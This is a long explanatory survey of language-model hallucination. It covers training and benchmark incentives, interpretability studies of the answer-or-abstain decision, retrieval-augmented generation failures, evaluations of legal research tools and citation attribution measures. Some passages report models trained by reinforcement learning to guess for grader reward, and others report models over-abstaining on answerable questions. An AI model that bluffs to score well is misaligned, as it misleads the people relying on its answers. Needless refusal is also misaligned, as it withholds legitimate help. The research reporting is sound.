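Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, can encourage guessing if the examples contain facts the model hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues cite an early result by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them. A plausible reason for the increase is that rewarding the model for answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess on other questions too.

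The incentive argument applies almost literally to reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If only correct answers score, even a guess with a one-in-fifty chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Song and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to refuse questions it can't answer.

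The effect of training depends on which responses it rewards. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that train models on human or AI preferences and have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often, and Moon cites one that learned to abstain every time.

In Moon's comparison of training stages, preference training made models in all four families more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. But their scores under the stated rule improved over the same stage, so the models became more overconfident on one kind of test without getting worse at deciding when to answer on another.

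Moon also tried training a model directly to follow thresholds, using OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, and examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better in a single-run test, so these failures may partly reflect the choice of model.

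### How much current models guess

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October the same firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current set of questions, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

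The most accurate models can guess more often than much weaker ones when they don't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, that share is only 8%. Small models can abstain well because recognizing that they don't know an answer may take less ability than knowing it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that knows no Māori and can safely decline any question in the language, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it can answer each one.

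These results give little sign that longer reasoning makes models guess less, though it gives them more time to detect their uncertainty. When Claude Fable 5.2 moved from high to maximum effort, its accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its wrong answers fell from about 13% to 12%, leaving the rate almost unchanged. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. These are small differences in a few models, but they suggest that extra reasoning helps models find answers more than it keeps them from guessing when they have none.

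A range from 4% to 59% is hard to explain by public tests alone, because all of these companies compete on much the same leaderboards. Nor can pretraining explain it, since every model goes through that. The companies must be making different choices in post-training, and those choices can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. (Those figures also come from the older questions, so they can't be compared with the 59%.)

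The spread therefore weakens the strong version of the incentive argument, in which guessing persists until the main tests change. It is still consistent with a weaker version, in which accuracy tests push every developer towards guessing but some resist more than others. That push may now be smaller, because the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Suppose a model knows half the answers. If it abstains on the rest, it earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 10. If it guesses the rest and gets a fifth of them right, it earns 6 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 6.

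Other parts of the index can still reward guessing. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised for giving no credit for "I don't know". But abstaining doesn't appear to lower a model's overall score much. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, although Opus guessed more than four times as often on the questions it couldn't answer.

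## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing

Models guess partly because training and tests reward guessing. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computation, have looked at what happens just before a model guesses and found signals that differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

As a model processes a question, it represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and MLP sublayers transform the information at a single token. Each adds its output to the hidden state, and the state of the prompt's last token after the final layer determines the first token of the answer. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

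### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features, to search for features that fired on only one of the two groups. The best ones worked for all four kinds of name. One fires on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another fires on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

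With the unknown-name feature added to its hidden state, the smaller model abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. In one example, it also abstained on a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were large, about twice the size of the hidden state.

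The features also affect recall. Attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend less to it when the unknown-name feature is active. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model. The same features control whether the chat version declines to answer, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

### A default that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In their account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for known names and answers suppress it, which happens with Jordan's name but not Batkin's. When they turned up the known-answer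 features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

A half-familiar name can therefore lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised him, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model abstained. This circuit seems to use recognition of a name as evidence that the model knows the requested fact, although a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact.

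The researchers acknowledge that the account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unknown-name features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model abstain.

### Measuring the choice

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, start from the decision to answer instead of from names. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score, or logit, for every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues list 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treat all others as opening an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

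Δ = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Probabilities are proportional to exponentials of logits, so its top answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as its top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

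Nguyen and colleagues calculated the margin for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue lack one of the documents needed to work out the answer. The mean AUROC was 0.81, meaning a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

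The margin tends to fall when a question has no answer, but it often stays above zero. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They made the opposite mistake at a similar rate, leaning towards abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the lowest rate on unanswerable questions, leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable ones.

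### Finding the components

To find out which components produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each promising attention head and MLP sublayer. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates:

1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
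2. Continue from there with an added pressure that pushes every gate open.
3. Go back to the result of step 1 and continue with a pressure that pushes every gate closed.

An irrelevant component's gate moves whichever way it is pushed. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open when pushed closed, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed when pushed open. These two kinds of component form the commit-abstain circuit, which makes up 5.2% of all components in the median model.

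One explanation attributes unsupported answers mostly to timing. Over the first 80% of the layers, contributions towards answering build up whether or not the model will abstain. When it correctly abstains, the total then drops sharply. When it wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, then drops too late or too little to make it abstain.

The labels for the two groups are less convincing. The gates sort components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by the direction in which they push. A component that pushed towards abstention only on unanswerable questions would help with the task in step 1, so its gate would stay open and it would count as "commitment-promoting". The results suggest that this matters. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all decisions flipped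 from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way, which they call counterintuitive. However, moderately amplifying each group did shift decisions in the direction of its label. The evidence that a small set of components controls the decision is therefore stronger than the evidence that one group simply promotes answering and the other opposes it.

### Reading the signal better

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether the model should answer. It was right on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, the average gain was 6.9 points. A similar network given randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right on about 69% of test questions, so the useful information seems to be concentrated in the circuit.

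Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The share of unanswerable questions that got an answer works out to about 25%, down only from about 30%. That share fell from 35% to 8% on KUQ but rose from 12% to 26% on MuSiQue, where the models had abstained very often to begin with. The network improves decisions about when to answer, but it doesn't reliably reduce hallucinations.

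### When answering is the default

A classifier that predicts abstention from a hidden state may only be picking up the wording of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B abstained only on questions about events after its training cutoff. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so a program with no access to the model's internals could predict many of the abstentions. Kazei therefore compared classifiers trained on the hidden state with the best of four such programs. Using the hidden state improved accuracy in telling abstentions from wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The 2.2-point gain for Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise.

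Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state towards abstention on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. With stronger pushes, nearly every reply opened with words like "As of", which usually begin its abstentions, but only 30% of the replies were abstentions and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden state, worked about as well. Pushing the hidden state the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers, so the model had not been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly.

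In Qwen, Kazei found features that mark an abstention but none that mark a wrong answer. Qwen seems to answer by default, whereas in Anthropic's account Claude abstains by default. Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. Meta trained Llama 3 to abstain on questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly.

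Making a model abstain more often may also have side effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing a harmful request share a dominant direction in the hidden state, and that features specific to each emerge sharply only in the final layers.

### Is hallucination a failure of control?

These results suggest, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, that hallucination is "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". Before a model writes anything, its hidden state carries information about whether it can answer, and changing that state can change whether it abstains. Yet the model often answers even when this signal indicates that it lacks the fact. If so, developers could reduce hallucinations without teaching the model new facts. Moon's experiment fits this view, since small models largely failed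 to apply a stated threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

But "carries information" is a weak claim. Nguyen and colleagues' formal argument requires only an AUROC above 0.5, and a model that often overrode a very faint signal might be behaving sensibly. A better test is how many mistakes could be prevented by using the signal well. Their trained network cut wrong decisions from about 31% to 19%, so on this evidence failures of control explain roughly two fifths of them. For the rest, the signal may be missing, or the network may not have found it.

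Some of the answers counted as mistakes may not be wrong. In one of the paper's two worked examples, the question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels this unanswerable, and Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could help, which is hardly a hallucination. In the other, Ministral 3B was given a passage stating that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and was asked whose key figures returned. It replied that Labour's did not, which comes close to correcting the false premise.

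Nguyen and colleagues don't study wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as what PGGB stands for. The models are also small, although the gain from the trained network held up in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues measure the decision at the first token, and Kazei switched off Qwen's written reasoning. A model that reasons at length before answering has many later chances to change that decision.

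### False beliefs

The most serious objection is that some hallucinations produce no warning signal. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 questions with known answers and sorted its errors by how much each depended on the name in the question. They measured this by blocking attention to the name and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. If the model answers that Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, was born in Portland, the name contributes little. The name matters more if the model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and the city often appear together in its training text.

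Inside the model, errors like the Obama one look much like correct recall. Detection methods separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors like the Johnston one. After being trained to abstain, the model did so on 82% of the Johnston type and 33% of the Obama type. The resemblance to correct recall comes partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, but the hidden states for the names, which they did not use for sorting, also looked alike.

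The control argument therefore works best for obscure names. Association errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often. The Karpathy answer seems to be an association error, since the model's familiarity with his name suppressed the features that should have led it to abstain.

A model may also know the right answer and still give a wrong one. *HACK* (2025) calls this "certainty misalignment" when the model is highly certain of its error, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing remedies do little for such cases. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They ask the same question in about ten wordings. If any wording gets the right answer, the fact was accessible, and a change of prompt may be enough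 to fix the error. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, the model probably needs outside information. In their comparison of 14 methods, internal signals detected these persistent errors better than the model's output did, which supports part of the control argument. But the detection methods flagged replies that already expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors.

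## How retrieval grounds an answer and why grounded answers can still be false

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply a fact that the model never learned. The retrieved documents change how probable each continuation is, but the model can still depart from them. An answer can therefore be false because the search returned the wrong documents or because the model departed from the right ones when writing.

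### One question, step by step

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under its present name. Suppose someone asks, "Who plays David in Alvin and the Chipmunks?" Their system would take four steps:

1. Split the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each.
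2. Score the passages against the question. One network turns each passage z into a vector d(z), and another turns the question x into a vector q(x). The score is their inner product, d(z)·q(x), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training teaches the networks to give high scores to passages that contain the answer.
3. Keep the k passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training.
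4. Generate an answer from the question and the passages.

In one version of their system, the model read each passage separately and combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here y is the answer, the sum runs over the k passages, and p(z | x) is a weight proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)). Suppose two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model assigns "Jason Lee" a probability of 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Newer systems usually put all the passages into one prompt, and many also attach citations to the answer.

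An early retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using a generator with 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters and no documents got 34.5% right. Lewis and colleagues could also update their system's answers by replacing the document collection, without retraining the model.

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave a model the question about David with and without ten passages from Google Search. Four passages correctly named Jason Lee, one mentioned Zachary Levi, who plays a character called Toby Seville, and five were irrelevant. The model answered correctly with the passages and wrongly without them. When asked to write a passage from memory, it put Levi in the role of David in every film.

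### Searching more than once

Some questions need several searches. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. A system has to find out that the game is part of the Mickey Mouse series before it can usefully look for the voice actor.

An agent is a model that chooses its own next step. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent's work as a loop. The agent keeps a working memory, which at first contains only the question. It then decides whether to run a search, reason about what it has, use another tool or stop. It adds the result to the memory, which it uses to make the next decision. When the agent stops, it writes an answer from everything it has gathered.

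When an agent can search repeatedly, its later searches can use names that the user didn't know, and it can try again after a poor result. A system that searches once has to answer from the results of that search.

### The right passage is missing

A high score shows that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may not answer it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found several examples in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study of commercial legal research tools. In one, Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact by people accused of morally wrongful acts, and retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

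Magesh and colleagues asked the same tool for notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case before a different judge. They think the search matched the plaintiff's surname and the word "judge", which appears nine times in an order of about 900 words.

Finding the right sources sometimes requires the reasoning that those sources are supposed to support. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was really about negligence, but a system has to work that out before it can search for the right sources.

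Searches often return poor results outside the law too. Wang and colleagues collected ten passages from Google Search for each of about 1,000 questions, and roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. One good passage can be enough, but the useless ones can mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.0% right without passages and 76.7% with them. On biomedical questions, where its knowledge from training was weaker, passages raised its accuracy from 50.4% to 58.0%. In a deliberately harsh test where every passage was unhelpful, adding them lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

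A model may also overlook a good passage. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, notes that moving a relevant passage within a long prompt changes how well models perform. Do Rosario and colleagues compared three commercial RAG products and found few wrong answers overall. They also looked more closely at one product's failures in pilot runs. In a third of those failures, the retrieved text contained the answer, but the product abstained or got it wrong.

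### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

Joren and colleagues use "context" to mean all the text supplied with a question, and define it as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer follows from it. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

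A passage can be sufficient to answer a question even if the answer it gives is false, such as a wrong date. Software can test for sufficiency before the model replies because the test doesn't require knowing the answer, whereas judging whether a passage supports a particular answer requires having that answer first.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after checking that its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. The model judged 55.4% of the contexts insufficient in MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, even though the dataset supplies the passages.

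Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decline is desirable, since the passages make more questions answerable. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

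Making a system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because leading models still got 35–62% of those questions right. Many of the answers were in the models' parametric knowledge, some yes-or-no questions could be guessed, and sometimes a passage supplied the one fact that the model was missing. Lewis and colleagues had also found that their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

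Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from two signals, whether the context is sufficient to answer the question and how confident the model is. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Using both signals instead of confidence alone raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model, but the sufficiency signal added nothing for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue.

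A blanket rule might still suit a company that wants answers only from its own files, since the extra correct answers are unsupported.

Better search can't solve the whole problem either. Even with sufficient context, the models gave some wrong answers, and they usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

### Memory in place of the documents

The web documents that Do Rosario and colleagues collected for 18 of their questions turned out to lack the facts needed to answer them. The researchers left these gaps unfilled to test directly whether a product falls back on parametric knowledge.

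Google's product answered in 53 of its 54 trials, while OpenAI's answered in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The difference between the last two amounts to about one question, which is too small to be meaningful. Google's product differs from both by much more than chance would explain.

An instruction to decline, which Google's and OpenAI's products both received, wasn't enough to prevent this. CustomGPT.ai's product didn't receive one, because its platform doesn't accept instructions with individual questions, yet it declined most often. Outside the 18 questions, 89% of its abstentions came when its search returned no citations, so it seems to decline when it finds nothing. Google's search returned passages almost every time, and its product almost always answered. The difference therefore seems to reflect a design choice about how to handle weak search results.

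Attached sources did not indicate that an answer was reliable. Outside the 18 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Google's wrong answers had retrieved passages attached. Most errors, Do Rosario and colleagues conclude, occur when a search returns material that doesn't settle the question. These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. Google's product attached passages to nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its wrong answers would have had them whatever caused the errors.

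A model can also switch from retrieved text to memory partway through a sentence. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, it relied heavily on a passage containing the title as it wrote "Sun". For the rest of the title, it relied on no passage much more than the others. The generator had learned the title in training and could complete it from "The Sun" without any documents.

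That was harmless because the memory was correct. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, studied harmful cases in Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They traced each output token back through the network to estimate how much each piece of earlier text had contributed to it. Compared with supported fragments, hallucinated fragments depended more on what the model had just written and less on the retrieved passages.

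Their explanation is that the model treats a factual detail as if it were connecting text. The model can safely predict words such as "and was also" from the words before them, but not a birthplace. If an answer has reached "Lee was born in", those words alone make some city probable, even if no passage names one. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and a sound conclusion would presumably also depend on what the model had written earlier.

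### When sources disagree

Wang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without passages from Google Search. On 19.2% of questions, one answer was right and the other wrong. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the one based on passages in 52.6%. Retrieval therefore corrected the answers to about 10% of all questions and spoiled about 9%, which is why overall accuracy rose by only one point, from 54.5% to 55.5%. Neither always trusting the documents nor always trusting memory would gain much on questions like these.

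Experiments with artificial conflicts have given different impressions of whether models prefer their memory or the documents they are given. Huang traces part of the difference to how researchers wrote the conflicting text. Some swapped a name in a true passage, for example by replacing "Jason Lee" with another actor. The rest of the passage may still describe Lee's career, so the false name fits badly. Others wrote a coherent account in which the false answer makes sense. They found that models readily accepted the account when it was the only outside evidence, and they thought its persuasiveness was part of the reason. A finding that models trust memory or trust documents may therefore depend as much on how the test passages were written as on the models.

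The correct response also depends on the task. A passage that names the previous holder of an office is enough to answer who held it according to the document, but not who holds it today.

Wang and colleagues' method, Astute RAG, handles conflicts by first having the model write down what it remembers as a passage, or nothing if it has nothing reliable. The system labels this passage as memory and the others as external. The model then groups the passages that agree, sets aside the irrelevant ones, proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable. For the question about David, it gave Jason Lee a confidence of 95% because several sources agreed, and Zachary Levi 25%.

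With this method, Claude's accuracy rose to 61.7%, and it chose the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts. Of the RAG methods compared, only this one did nearly as well as the model without retrieval when every passage was unhelpful.

The labels are a simple form of provenance, the record of which documents or passages an answer is based on. They contributed little to the method's improvement over ordinary retrieval. Removing them lowered overall accuracy from 59.2% to 58.6%, while ordinary retrieval with Gemini scored 53.7%. The first two figures match the runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA.

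Provenance may still matter, because these labels only separated memory from search results and didn't distinguish an official record from a forum post. Agreement between passages can also mislead. Huang points out that several retrieved passages may be copies of one article, so the four that named Jason Lee might all come from one source.

### When one search misleads the next

An agent's early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose an agent wrongly decides that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to a series about Donald Duck. It would then search for Donald's original voice actor, find good sources and report the name accurately. Each of these steps would look sound, and the final citation might fully support the name. Huang calls this a coherent answer about the wrong subject, and Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucinations among the severe risks of such systems.

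Long chains of steps are fragile because errors compound. If an answer depends on four steps, each is right 95% of the time and the agent never catches a mistake, all four will be right about 81% of the time. But an agent can catch mistakes, for instance when a later search contradicts an earlier one. How much this offsets the compounding has to be measured, and there is less evidence on it than on the other failures. Joren and colleagues found that models were especially prone to hallucinate on insufficient context when a question needed several facts, but those models received a fixed set of passages and did not search for themselves.

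A fair comparison of agents would give each one the same documents and score its retrieved evidence separately from its answers. Otherwise, Huang notes, one can't tell whether an agent improved because it found a missing passage or because it made better use of a passage it already had.

### Legal research tools and their vendors' claims

Legal publishers promoted retrieval as a near-complete solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. The set consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes, 30 about simple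 facts and 22 with a false premise.

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4, which had no access to documents. People with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. A fourth scorer, who had not seen the first scores, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

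Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because 62% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it declined, didn't address the question or gave no source for its main claims. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21%, Westlaw in about 44% and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half.

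Magesh and colleagues argue that links to real documents are not enough to justify LexisNexis's slogan, because a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also provide them.

They compared the answers with the lists of retrieved documents to identify what caused the hallucinations. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that involved each cause. Some answers had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

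| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw often found useful documents but misread them. In one answer, it reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game Second Life. The passage actually described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Lexis+ AI stated a rule that let police search a car when the driver had no identification, and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned that rule. In both examples the citation was real and on topic. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which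 gave them more chances to include at least one error.

The study refutes the claims of near-zero hallucination, but its questions were meant to be challenging, so its rates don't measure how often a lawyer would get wrong answers to everyday questions. The comparison with GPT-4 may also overstate the benefit of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and to cite cases, which could have made it more likely to guess.

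The tools have changed since then, and LexisNexis had released a new version before the study came out. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises two later tests. In a randomized trial with 127 law students, those using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval did better analysis but introduced hallucinations. In the other test, in July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI found that three legal tools were 78–81% accurate, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for human lawyers.

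Both results are encouraging for retrieval, but neither test included the products that Magesh and colleagues examined, so they don't show whether those products now hallucinate less often. An accuracy of 80% also doesn't imply a hallucination rate of 20%, since an answer can lose marks for being incomplete. The Vals AI test suggests that a specialised legal database is no longer a clear advantage on every task. ChatGPT outperformed the legal tools on five types of question, although accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required comparing the law across many states.

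## When a source supports an answer, and when the answer came from it

The word "provenance" covers two relations between a claim and a source. A passage supports a claim if a reader could rightly say "according to this source, the claim holds". A model used a passage if it would have been less likely to make the claim without it. A passage can support a claim that the model wrote from memory, and a model can also misread a passage and base a claim on it that the passage doesn't support. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the first relation "corroborative" attribution and the second "contributive" attribution.

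### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave support an exact definition, which they call "Attributable to Identified Sources". In their main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Checking this against a source takes two steps:

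1. Interpret the reply in context. The full claim is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released".
2. Ask whether a typical reader would agree that, according to the source, this claim holds.

A Wikipedia passage supports the claim by giving Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. Support can also depend on the date of the conversation, which is part of the context. The passage gives the date of Harrison's death as November 2001, so it supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in a conversation from 2021 but not in one from 2010.

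A reply that nobody can interpret fails at the first step. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", a reader would not know which band it meant. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source from their annotators during this step, because people who can see the source may fill in what an unclear reply leaves out.

A supported claim can contain less information than its source but not more. "In 1968" follows from "in November 1968", but not the other way round. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) call a claim that follows from its source "entailed". They require a paraphrase to keep all the information in the quotes it cites.

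### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used the same test to score whole answers:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

They count each sentence as one statement and leave out those that make no claim about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would be very low.

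Suppose an answer about Harrison contains four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited sources | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist. | A biography that confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | An album guide that confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| He was born in 1943, and the album came out in 1968. | The biography for his birth and the guide for the release | Yes | 2 of 2 |
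| The album sold a million copies. | A review with no sales figures | No | 0 of 1 |

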